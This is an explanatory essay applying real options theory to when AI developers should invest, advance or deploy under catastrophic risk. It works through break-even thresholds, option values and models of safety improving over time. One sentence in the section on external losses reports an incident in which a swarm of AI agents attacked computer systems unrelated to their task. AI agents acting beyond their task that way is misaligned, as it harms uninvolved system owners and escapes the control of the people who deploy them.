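# When to invest in advanced AI under catastrophic risk: the value of waiting when losses are private or shared

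## What is being timed, and who pays if it goes wrong?

Real options theory is the part of economics that studies when, rather than whether, to make an irreversible investment, meaning one whose cost can't be recovered or whose consequences can't be undone. A company that builds a factory this year gives up the chance to see next year's prices before building. Economists call this freedom to invest later the option to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, summarizes the standard result that a firm should generally require more than a positive expected profit before making an irreversible investment with uncertain payoffs. The larger the loss from a mistake would be, the stronger the case for delay looks.

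Advanced AI seems to fit this description unusually well. The outcomes are very uncertain and the sums are enormous. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were on course to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. Some of the people building the technology think it could end in disaster, but they are pressing ahead anyway. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that developers must slow the rate at which their models improve. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Between the two essays, his company published a prospectus for selling shares to the public in which it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026),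 in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported. The finance scholar David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sees the same puzzle in the behaviour of states. He observes that classical real options theory predicts delay in a contest this volatile, while the United States and China accelerate.

This need not be a contradiction. Amodei's reasons for carrying on are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and careful developers can build it safely. To an economist, these are claims about preemption (moving early to stop a rival from moving first), the size of the benefits, and the odds of getting them without a catastrophe. Nobody has good numbers for any of these, but a model can at least show how they trade off against each other and against the value of waiting.

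### Spending, advancing, deploying

"When to invest in AI" can mean at least three decisions, and economists have built models of each.

A developer's spending on chips, data centres and long contracts for computing power is financially irreversible. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases and must pay much of that however little its customers use. The potential loss is large but limited, and signing a lease does not itself cause a catastrophe. A data centre can also keep running last year's models. But the commitments make it more expensive to wait later, because Anthropic must expand its revenue rapidly to meet them, according to its prospectus.

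Developing the technology further is a different decision. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each advance until they choose to stop. The danger in their model comes from developing the technology, not from using it. It is as if there were an unknown threshold, and crossing it irreversibly ended every firm's profits. A firm that stops before the threshold keeps earning from what it has already built and adds no further risk. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a firm cannot restart once it has stopped. Waiting usually keeps a firm's choice open, but here a firm does that by continuing, which adds risk in the meantime.

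The choice can also be about how fast to advance. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power goes into research on stronger models. In Gan's illustrative scenario, cutting that share from 50 to 25 percent postpones AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain from month 18 to about month 22. The delay is that short because the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing while it holds back. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also calls for slower gains in capability, and says this does not mean halting the training of models.

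Tan models the timing of deployment. Two rivals work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all the cognitive work that people can do, and the game ends when one of them deploys it. In the model, catastrophe cannot happen before deployment, which brings either a prize or ruin. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* also treats deployment as irreversible, but only because a firm cannot get back what it paid to install the system, a much smaller loss than ruin.

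These differences affect what a delay achieves. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how much capability increases, not how fast. If a developer halts training, the models already in use keep running. If it makes the same capability gains more slowly, it adds months of exposure without reducing the danger of each training step, unless safety research in the extra time lowers both dangers. Whether waiting is safer therefore depends on which decision is delayed and what happens in the meantime.

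### Private, shared and external losses

The other half of the problem is who bears the loss. A *private* loss falls only on the actor who caused it. For example, many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. If they did, Anthropic alone would still owe the money under its cloud contracts, and its rivals might gain the customers.

A *shared* loss falls on every rival. If one laboratory loses control of its AI and the result destroys the whole industry, a competitor that held back for years loses everything along with the one that rushed. Gan's racing model and *Racing to Ruin* both assume shared losses, as does Tan. In ordinary business risk, by contrast, a firm that stays out of a bad investment is safe from it.

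An *external* loss falls on people outside the contest. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei calls this the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, after the developer OpenAI and a company that hosts AI models. He judged the economic damage minimal, but any loss to the owners of those systems was external because they were not competing for OpenAI's prize.

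Real disasters mix the three kinds of loss. Human extinction is a shared loss for the rivals and an external one for everyone else. Even a perfectly coordinated industry may serve only its own interests. In Gan's racing model, the coordinated laboratories maximise their joint payoff, which excludes harm beyond their own stakes. Compulsory insurance would normally turn part of an external loss into a private cost by making a company pay premiums for the harm it might do to others. But according to Anthropic's prospectus, even the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

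### A worked case

Four quantities are enough to put this into numbers. V is the value of a successful AI system to whoever wins it. I is the sunk cost of the investment, which the actor pays whatever happens. D is the loss that each affected actor suffers in a catastrophe. π, the safety probability, is the chance that deployment does not end in catastrophe. Tan uses these and a fifth, the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second, which is zero in a winner-take-all contest.

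Expected profit is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability:

expected profit = πV − (1 − π)D − I

Take I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100, in any unit of money. The actor pays 10 for certain and faces a one-in-five chance of losing 100, which counts as an expected loss of 20. Expected profit is therefore 0.8V − 30. Setting it to zero gives the break-even value, the V at which deploying neither gains nor loses on average:

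V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π = (10 + 20) / 0.8 = 37.5

Tan calls this the "survival threshold". On either side of it the case looks like this:

| Value of success (V) | Result if deployment is safe | Result in a catastrophe | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | +15 | −110 | −10 |
| 37.5 | +27.5 | −110 | 0 |
| 50 | +40 | −110 | +10 |

If the actor lost only the investment in a failure, the break-even value would be 10 / 0.8 = 12.5, so the possible catastrophe triples the break-even value. It is also very sensitive to the safety probability, falling to about 22 at a probability of 0.9 and rising to 120 at 0.5.

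Losses to outsiders don't change the actor's threshold for deploying. If a catastrophe would also cost outsiders 1,000, the actor still expects to gain 10 at V = 50, while the outsiders expect to lose 200, not counting any benefits they would get from a safe system.

The numbers are only illustrative. The one-in-five chance of catastrophe falls within the 10 to 25 percent range that Amodei, according to Nolan, has given for the probability that AI destroys humanity, though that range is for AI as a whole, not a single deployment. The value of D is harder to defend because Tan treats it as the monetary equivalent of ruin, and someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad would not accept any risk of it for a finite prize.

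Fixing π is also open to a reasonable objection. Amodei rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a set chance of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the odds. Tan's model partly reflects this, since its safety probability rises with the time spent on safety research. The 0.8 is therefore best read as the odds on one particular day.

Models that follow the danger through time instead use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. In an example from Gan's paper on risk ceilings, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once. A safety probability of 0.8 corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about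 0.22, which an actor would accumulate in about 22 months at that rate.

### What the break-even value leaves open

At V = 50, deploying now is better than never deploying, but an actor can usually also wait. By waiting, it might learn that the system is unsafe and avoid a loss of 110, or it might improve the odds in the meantime. The option value of waiting is the gain from keeping the choice open rather than deciding today, and it could well exceed 10. The break-even formula doesn't include this value, and Tan explicitly leaves valuing the option to later research. That leaves the question of how much delay is worth to a decision-maker with no rivals.

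When an actor has rivals, it matters who bears the loss. At V = 25 a lone actor would stay out, since deploying loses 10 on average. With a competitor, one has to look for an equilibrium, a set of plans from which no actor gains by departing alone, though the result may still be bad for all of them. The break-even value is 37.5 whether the loss of 100 is private or shared, because the deploying actor bears its own 100 either way. But an actor that stands aside while the other deploys expects to lose nothing if the loss is private, and 20 if it is shared. Tan argues that the shared-loss term drops out when an actor compares going first with going second, and calls this the cancellation effect. This challenges many people's first guess, that a disaster nobody can escape should restrain everybody.

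Uncertainty does not always make actors cautious. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a 2004 warning from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that not every decision taken in stages is a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose, and a genuine decision still to make. A rival that deploys first may take away the right to act later, and a shared catastrophe removes the limit on losses because the actor that waited suffers it too. Even for an actor with no rivals, delay may be dangerous if the systems already in use can do harm while it decides.

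## How much is it worth to wait before an irreversible investment?

Economists first put a value on waiting in the 1970s, while studying what to do with forests and wild land. One case was a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Analysts usually judged such projects by replacing every uncertain cost and benefit with its average, and approved them if the total was positive. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved that this method leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, also found that in certain important cases, uncertainty lowers the net benefit of a project that damages the environment.

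Waiting can be valuable because the two mistakes planners could make are not equally bad. If they wrongly leave a forest alone, they can still build a road through it next year, but they can't restore the forest after wrongly building the road. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, works through the case of a forest that could become farmland now or later. If the forest turns out to hold something precious, such as genetic information, keeping it for good is worth 320, while keeping it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140. If it holds nothing special, the figures are 60 and 140. An owner who waits to find out gets 320 in the good case and 140 in the bad one. An owner who commits today to keeping the forest for good may end up with 60, and one who clears it today gives up any chance of the 320.

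### A year of testing

The same reasoning applies to the AI system in the worked case, with V = 50, I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.8. Suppose the actor will know for certain after one year whether the system is safe. Suppose also that 1.1 next year is worth the same as 1 today, and no rival can deploy in the meantime. An actor that waits will invest only if the system proves safe, and will then gain 50 − 10 = 40.

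| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | 40 − 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 200 − 10 = −170 |
| Wait, then invest only if safe | 0.8 × 40 / 1.1 = 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Option value of waiting | 19.1 | 29.1 |

If the possible loss is 100, investing now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 29.1, so the option value of waiting is the difference, 19.1. If the possible loss is 1,000, investing now carries a large expected loss, but waiting is still worth 29.1 because an actor that waits never deploys an unsafe system. The option value is then the full 29.1, since an actor that had to decide today would do best to stay out and get nothing.

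Even with the smaller loss, V must exceed 312.5 for investing at once to beat waiting, which is more than eight times the break-even value of 37.5. The gap is so large partly because the example favors waiting, since a single year resolves all the uncertainty and the investor gives up only the interest on the prize.

Environmental economists use a slightly different measure, quasi-option value, which is the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting without learning. An actor that waited a year and learned nothing would still invest, and its expected profit of 10 would be worth 10/1.1 = 9.1 today. The quasi-option value is therefore 29.1 − 9.1 = 20.0. The option value is 0.9 smaller because it also counts the loss from delaying a project already worth 10.

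Economists have disagreed about whether the difference between quasi-option value and option value matters. Option value comes from finance, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made it standard with their 1994 textbook on investment under uncertainty. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two are formally equivalent. Traeger (2014) distinguishes them in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, treating quasi-option value as the value of learning if one postpones the investment, and Dixit and Pindyck's option value as the net value of postponing it. The numbers above support Traeger's reading, though the gap is small whenever waiting loses little. Fisher's more useful point is that neither value exists unless the actor learns something while waiting and can still act on it.

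These values vary a great deal in practice. According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that uncertainty justified conserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but that it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. The cost of committing now, without another year to learn, was more than 75 percent of the average amount people would pay for the improvement. However, the study had only 158 respondents, and answers about hypothetical payments are a weak guide to what a company would do with a large investment.

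### The bad news principle

When the catastrophe in the AI example became ten times worse, the value of investing now collapsed but the value of waiting did not change. This illustrates what economists, following Ben Bernanke, call the bad news principle. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1983) sought to explain why business investment swings so sharply from year to year. He argued that firms weigh the extra returns from starting early against the information they would gain by waiting, and that events with unclear consequences temporarily make waiting more attractive.

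According to Bernanke (1980), a working paper with the same title, a firm should invest in a single project only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. In the AI example, delay costs 2.9, because a gain worth 32 on average is worth only 29.1 if it arrives a year late. If the actor invests now, it has a one-in-five chance of learning that it has lost 110, so the expected mistake is 22. Waiting is therefore better by 22 − 2.9 = 19.1, which is again the option value. When D is 1,000, the expected mistake rises to 202, while the cost of delay is still 2.9.

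Good news does not affect this comparison, because the actor benefits from it either way. An example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows this. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year, and building only if the price goes up, is worth $386, so the firm should wait.

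If the good price is $300 instead of $150, building now is worth $1,050 and waiting is worth $1,136. Both figures are higher than before, but waiting is still ahead by the same $86. If the good price stays at $150 and the bad price falls from $50 to $20, building now is worth only $150, waiting is still worth $386, and the gap grows to $236. The firm's decision therefore depends on today's price, the cost of the factory and how bad the bad news could be. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that a firm collects the profits that follow good news whether it enters now or waits, so when the news is good, the two choices differ only in what happens before it arrives.

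The AI example is less clear-cut, because waiting also postpones the prize. A larger prize V therefore strengthens the case for investing now, but only by about 0.07 per unit, while each extra unit of the possible loss D weakens it by 0.2. If the possible loss is 1,000, the prize must be almost 2,800 to justify investing at once.

The value of waiting stays at 29.1 in the example only because the test is perfect. Suppose instead that the test passes every safe system but also some unsafe ones. With a loss of 100, waiting is the better choice even if the test catches only one unsafe system in twenty. With a loss of 1,000, the test must catch more than 84 percent of them. Otherwise, deploying has a negative expected payoff even after a pass, so the year of waiting gains nothing. The larger the possible loss, the more accurate the test must be for waiting to have any value.

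Bernanke also separates uncertainty that will soon shrink from uncertainty that won't. Only the first kind gives a reason to wait. If another year of research would leave developers just as unsure about safety as they are now, the option value of waiting for safety news is zero, however serious the risk. The actor should then go by expected profit, investing at V = 50 if D is 100 and never investing if D is 1,000. Waiting could still be worthwhile for another reason, such as news about the size of the prize.

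### When the prize keeps changing

News about the value of a technology usually arrives gradually, because prices, costs and demand keep changing. An actor that waits a year will still be uncertain at the end of it. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) worked out when to invest under this kind of uncertainty, and their solution became the basic model of real options theory.

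They assume that V follows a random walk in proportional terms, which means that it moves by random percentages. A 10 percent rise is as likely when V is 20 as when it is 200. In symbols:

dV = (r − δ)V dt + σV dz

Here dV is the change in V over a very short time dt, and dz is random noise that averages zero. The other symbols are:

- **r** is the interest rate on a safe investment.
- **δ** (delta) is the yearly cost of not yet having invested, as a fraction of V. Pindyck compares it to the dividend on a share, which goes to the owner of the share and not to someone who merely holds an option to buy it.
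- **σ** (sigma) is the volatility, or roughly how many percent V typically moves up or down in a year.

Call the value of the option F. An actor that waits earns nothing from the project yet, so its whole return must come from growth in F. Setting the expected growth equal to the interest rate gives an equation with a solution of the form F = AV^β. A is a constant, and β (beta) measures how strongly the option responds to the prize: when V rises by 1 percent, F rises by about β percent. Putting this form back into the equation leaves a quadratic:

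½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

It has one root above 1 and one below zero. The negative root would make the option most valuable when the prize was almost worthless, so β must be the root above 1.

The remaining step is to find the V at which the actor should stop waiting. In Pindyck's version a firm pays I and receives a project worth V. The AI actor in effect pays 30, the sunk cost of 10 plus an expected loss of 20, and receives something worth 0.8V. At the right moment to invest, the option must be worth exactly the profit from using it, 0.8V − 30. The two values must also be rising at the same rate at that point, since otherwise the actor could do better by moving a little earlier or later. Together these conditions give:

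investment threshold = β/(β − 1) × break-even value

The fraction β/(β − 1) is the investment multiple. It is always above 1 if there is any volatility, so break-even is never enough. With a break-even value of 37.5 and r at 4 percent, the results are:

| σ | δ | β | Multiple | Threshold V | Value of the option at V = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2 | 2 | 75 | 13.3 |
| 40% | 4% | 1.37 | 3.73 | 140 | 20.1 |
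| 20% | 8% | 3.56 | 1.39 | 52 | 10.1 |
| 40% | 8% | 1.78 | 2.28 | 86 | 14.8 |

At V = 50, an actor could invest today for an expected profit of 10, but the option is worth more than that in every row, so the actor should wait. Higher volatility makes waiting more attractive because the actor can invest if V rises sharply and hold off if it falls sharply. A higher δ makes waiting less attractive. If δ were zero, the actor would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest.

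A multiple of 2 does not require extreme assumptions. McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper gives it as a rule of thumb for a project whose value has no upward or downward trend and whose variance (σ²) equals the interest rate. At an interest rate of 4 percent, that means a volatility of 20 percent, which is about that of the stock market, and a single new technology is probably more volatile. Even if investors expect V to shrink by 5 percent a year, the multiple can still be 1.2. McDonald and Siegel suggest that a government should apply the same thinking when deciding whether to build a canal through the Everglades in Florida, where the wildlife would never recover from a mistake.

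More uncertainty therefore makes the opportunity to invest more valuable, but makes companies less likely to use it. Pindyck thinks this explains what oil companies did in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and uncertainty about future prices rose. The companies paid more than ever for land with oil under it but spent less on developing it.

The bad news principle still holds in models with a continuously changing prize. Maoz shows that the equal-slopes condition is the same comparison between the profits lost through delay and the saving from paying later. So a regulation that cuts profits only above the level at which a firm would enter anyway does not change when the firm enters.

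Nobody knows σ or δ for an AI system that doesn't exist, so the table shouldn't be read as a forecast for AI. Pindyck's preferred method avoids part of this problem by finding traded assets whose prices move with V and using the market's valuation of the risk. He warns that this may fail for a new product unrelated to any existing one, and that without such assets there is no theory for determining the correct discount rate. Shares in AI companies might track the value of AGI to some extent, but they would be a poor guide to a world in which AGI had caused a catastrophe. The thresholds of 75 and 140 are useful mainly for showing how much a change in volatility alone can move the threshold.

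Tan models V as the same kind of random walk, but his thresholds don't depend on volatility because he compares only the payoffs on the day of deployment. A patient actor with no rivals would use a threshold of 75 or 140 instead of Tan's survival threshold of 37.5.

### Why the safety probability has to stand still

The thresholds so far assume that the safety probability π stays at 0.8. If π rises while the actor waits, the expected loss falls and the chance of getting the prize improves. The break-even value then drops, and so does the threshold, which is a multiple of it. At a volatility of 20 percent and a δ of 4 percent, the threshold is 75 when π is 0.8 and about 44 when π is 0.9, so an actor with a prize V of 50 should wait in the first case and invest in the second. When safety improves with time, the right threshold changes too, so the model needs to include the date as well as V.

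Because π is fixed, waiting in this model doesn't make anyone safer. An actor that waits until V reaches 75 faces the same one-in-five chance of catastrophe as it would have faced at 50, but the prize is now large enough to justify the gamble. In the two-period example, the prize stayed the same and the actor learned whether the danger was real. Someone who says that developers should wait because AI is so uncertain could mean waiting for a larger prize or waiting to learn about safety, and only learning about safety reduces the danger.

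Raising the catastrophic loss D to 1,000 also affects the two examples differently. It does not change the value of waiting in the two-period case. In the other example, π is fixed and the actor can never rule out the catastrophe, so the higher loss raises the break-even value to 262.5 and, at the lower volatility, the threshold to 525. The option at V = 50 loses most of its value.

McDonald and Siegel do allow for one sudden event, in which V drops to zero before the firm has invested, for example because a competitor releases a better product. For a risk-neutral investor, this has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If the prize had a 4 percent chance per year of vanishing, the threshold would fall from 75 to about 62. But the firm would lose only the opportunity, which is very different from a catastrophe caused by the investment itself.

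### Sudden breakthroughs and backlashes

AI has had many sudden setbacks and advances. In 1973 a critical report ended a period of British investment in the field. A boom in expert systems, programs that imitated the judgment of specialists, collapsed at the end of the 1980s and hundreds of firms went bankrupt. Advances in deep learning from 2006 set off a new boom. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) made an early attempt to apply real options theory to AGI, and replaced the smooth random walk with jumps of this kind.

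In their model a firm or government agency spends a constant amount C per year on research. At every moment it can launch what it has, carry on, or give up. Waiting is no longer free, because carrying on means paying for more research. With interest, the total cost after T years is:

I(T) = C(e^(rT) − 1) / r

At 4 percent interest, a project that costs 1 a year has cost about 12 after ten years and about 31 after twenty. The profit at which the firm should launch is again a multiple of the total cost, so it rises the longer the research goes on. The profit the firm could make by launching jumps up after a breakthrough and down after a backlash. After the launch, its profits jump in response to a second set of events, such as a new use for the system or a government's decision to restrict it.

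Gries and Naudé find that more frequent or larger jumps during the research period can bring the launch forward, but only if the upward jumps outweigh the downward ones by enough. If the downward jumps are as strong as the upward ones on average, the expected wait before launch is infinite. A firm that expects favourable jumps after launch may enter the market with its first workable prototype, even one with safety problems, because further research seems less worthwhile than getting started. These results agree only partly with the basic model, in which more volatility always raises the threshold, because Gries and Naudé change the average direction of V's movement as well as its variability. A more favourable trend can shorten the research.

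They conclude that AGI will take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs. If anyone builds it, they expect it to be a government or a very large company such as Google or Alibaba, which can keep paying for many years without a result. They also hope an arms race will be easier to avoid with so few competitors.

The equations don't fully support the conclusion about cost. The model gives an expected length and cost for the project, but Gries and Naudé don't estimate the jumps, the annual spending or how much any firm could afford. Spending by Google and the other giants supports part of the forecast. Anthropic fits it less well, since it was a small start-up in 2022 and has still been able to take on huge cloud contracts. Investors were evidently willing to pay for a long project before it had reached its goal, partly because the intermediate products were worth selling.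 The model has only one launch, so it leaves out income from such products. It also leaves out catastrophe. In the model, a backlash can wipe out a firm's expected profits, but the firm never loses more than it has spent.

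## How long should a single decision-maker wait while safety improves?

In the models so far, an actor could wait for a bigger prize or for news, but the AI system never became safer. If research instead makes launching less dangerous every year, waiting can be worthwhile even for an actor that learns nothing. The actor must then decide when further improvement no longer justifies the delay.

Let x be the chance that a launch ends in ruin, which is 1 − π in the earlier notation. It starts at x₀ and falls at a steady rate λ (lambda):

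x(t) = x₀e^(−λt)

A λ of 20 percent means that the risk falls by about 18 percent in a year, because the improvement keeps applying to a smaller remainder. Delay costs k per year. Part of k is ordinary discounting, and the rest is background danger, the yearly chance that something else takes the prize away first. To begin with, ignore anything the actor enjoys before the launch, and suppose that a failure costs nothing except the prize. If success is worth W, a launch at time t is worth on average:

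W(1 − x(t))e^(−kt)

Over a short period, waiting raises the chance of success at the rate λx. It also shrinks the value of the existing chance, 1 − x, at the rate k. The actor should wait as long as λx is larger than k(1 − x), and launch when the two are equal:

x = k/(λ + k), which happens at t = (1/λ) ln[x₀(λ + k)/k]

If x₀ is already below k/(λ + k), the actor should launch at once. For a starting risk of 50 percent and a k of 2.5 percent, the results are:

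| λ | Best wait | Risk at launch | Expected value, as a share of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 50% | 50% |
| 8% | 9.3 years | 24% | 60% |
| 20% | 7.5 years | 11% | 74% |
| 100% | 3.0 years | 2.4% | 90% |

When λ is 2 percent, a year of waiting lowers the risk by about 1 percentage point but loses 1.25 points' worth of the prize, so waiting isn't worth it. When λ is 100 percent, nearly all the danger is gone after three years, and waiting longer would gain little. The wait is longest, at a little over nine years, when λ is about 8 percent. Both slow and fast progress therefore favour an early launch, but with slow progress the decision-maker accepts an even chance of ruin because waiting would leave it worse off, while with fast progress it has almost eliminated the risk by the time it launches.

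### Adding a loss

A failure usually costs more than the missing prize. If it also brings a loss of D, the acceptable risk becomes:

x = k/(λ + k) × W/(W + D)

The new fraction, W/(W + D), is the highest risk worth taking if the risk were never going to fall. The timing rule scales it down because the actor can wait for the risk to fall. With D equal to W and λ at 20 percent, the acceptable risk halves to 5.6 percent and the wait grows from 7.5 years to 11.

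In the worked case from the first section, the actor gains 40 if the system is safe and loses 110 if it isn't, with a starting risk of 20 percent. Launching today is worth 10. With the same λ and k, the best plan is to wait about nine and a half years, until the risk falls to 3 percent. That plan is worth about 28 today. If the catastrophic loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the best wait would be about 19 years. The wait grows much more slowly than the loss because, at this λ, the risk keeps halving every three and a half years, however small it gets.

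The extra loss matters only if the actor can avoid it by waiting. A 2021 model by Binder (listed as a forerunner in Bostrom's 2026 *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*) weighs the risk of launching against the risk that humanity dies out from some other cause in the meantime. Under Binder's rule, the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a safe launch equals the background rate of extinction. If the launch risk falls exponentially, the acceptable risk is again k/(λ + k). D does not appear in the formula because extinction is equally bad whatever causes it. If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background rate is 0.1 percent, the acceptable risk is about 1 percent. The model also implies that if the background danger never goes away, humanity should eventually launch however dangerous the system is, since it would otherwise die out.

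### Forty years or 1,400

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. His analysis is "person-affecting", which means it counts only the interests of people who already exist.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below 97.1 percent. This is the W/(W + D) cutoff, with W = 1,360 years to gain and D = 40 years to lose.

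The 97 percent cutoff depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33 percent. A launch at 97 percent risk would also almost certainly kill everybody, and only the very long lifespans in the remaining 3 percent of cases offset those deaths in the average.

When delay is possible, Bostrom's actor should usually wait for a much lower risk. The cost of delay, k, is 2.5 percent a year, the death rate of someone with 40 years left. Some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

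| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Discounting the future at 3 percent a year lengthens the wait in the 10 percent row, at a starting risk of 50 percent, from 9.4 years to 11.3. Most of the 1,400 years are far away, so discounting reduces the value of a successful launch and lowers the now-or-never cutoff from 97 percent to 44 percent. Discounting also increases the loss from delay, but the wait still lengthens because the lower cutoff outweighs the rise in k. If safety were not improving, discounting would change the best choice for an actor facing a 50 percent risk from launching immediately to never launching.

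The effect reverses if life after the launch is also much better. If life is twice as good, the wait at the same 3 percent discount rate is only 6.7 years. As the improvement grows without limit, the wait falls towards 3.6 years, because the actor then cares only about reaching the new era.

Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying now, which suggests that they value the thousandth year of life less than the next one. Bostrom allows for this with a mild degree of risk aversion taken from health economics, which lengthens the delay from 6.7 years to 8.4. The launch then still has a 21 percent chance of killing everyone, a risk that few regulators would accept for anything else, even though a delay of that length can look cautious.

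### Pausing at the end or at the start

Bostrom expects safety research to progress at a moderate pace until researchers have an AGI-level system to study, then very fast for a few months, and then more slowly as they run out of easy problems. In one scenario, risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year for the five years after that. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5 percent a year.

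Under the timing rule, with k at 5.5 percent (2.5 for mortality and 3 for discounting), the acceptable risk is about 16 percent while safety is improving by 25 percent a year, but about 52 percent once improvement slows to 5 percent. The actual risk when improvement slows is 26 percent, which was too high to accept while research was going quickly but becomes acceptable because further waiting would reduce it so little.

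If researchers learn most from the finished system, it can make sense to build it quickly. In a scenario where AGI would normally take five years and the starting risk is 20 percent, Bostrom's actor would skip those five years if it could and then pause for 1.3 years. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means reaching the capability quickly and then being ready to pause before deploying it widely.

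The actor could also test the system during the pause. Bostrom models a crude test in which a system with a 20 percent risk, for example, fails 20 percent of the time. He assumes the actor starts with no idea which of seven risk levels is correct. Testing always makes the actor better off, but it doesn't always make the actor more cautious. In one scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to just over 5 and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, because the actor no longer has to hold back systems that keep passing.

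The burst of progress is an assumption. Bostrom's model also assumes that AI can't cause a catastrophe before launch, whereas Gan's paper on risk ceilings allows every AI system before then to carry some risk. Research may be more productive later, but postponing it leaves earlier systems with less protection, and a late pause can't undo a catastrophe that has already happened.

Gan studies a plan called "learn-then-replay", which works in nearly the opposite order. A laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models along the path it would have followed at full speed. Its stock of chips grows in the meantime, so the same development later uses a smaller share of the chips and leaves more for safety research. In Gan's scenario, one version of this plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose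 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

These figures depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, which is fitted to the judgments of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety would halve the danger every 2.9 months, or cut it by about 94 percent in a year. From a starting risk of 50 percent, Bostrom's formula would give a wait of less than a year and a half if the risk of launching fell that fast, 9.4 years if it fell by 10 percent a year, and no wait if it fell by 1 percent a year. An actor choosing a date today would be guessing at the most important number, so it should expect to revise the date as it learns how quickly the risk is falling.

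Changes in medicine could matter as much, because k in Bostrom's model mostly reflects ageing and disease. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years even without AGI, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. Bostrom also warns that real pauses can go wrong, for example by coming too early, pushing research towards less careful developers, or becoming permanent bans. He doesn't claim that the model supports any particular policy.

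### How much risk is prosperity worth?

In Bostrom's analysis, most of the benefit of AI comes from longer life. The economist Charles Jones first considered a different benefit, faster economic growth, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). He found that the acceptable risk depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. In his example, an AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Society should switch it off when another year of growth is no longer worth that risk.

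A year of an American's life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, or roughly six times average consumption. At 10 percent growth and 1 percent risk, continuing is worthwhile until that ratio reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ (gamma), which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

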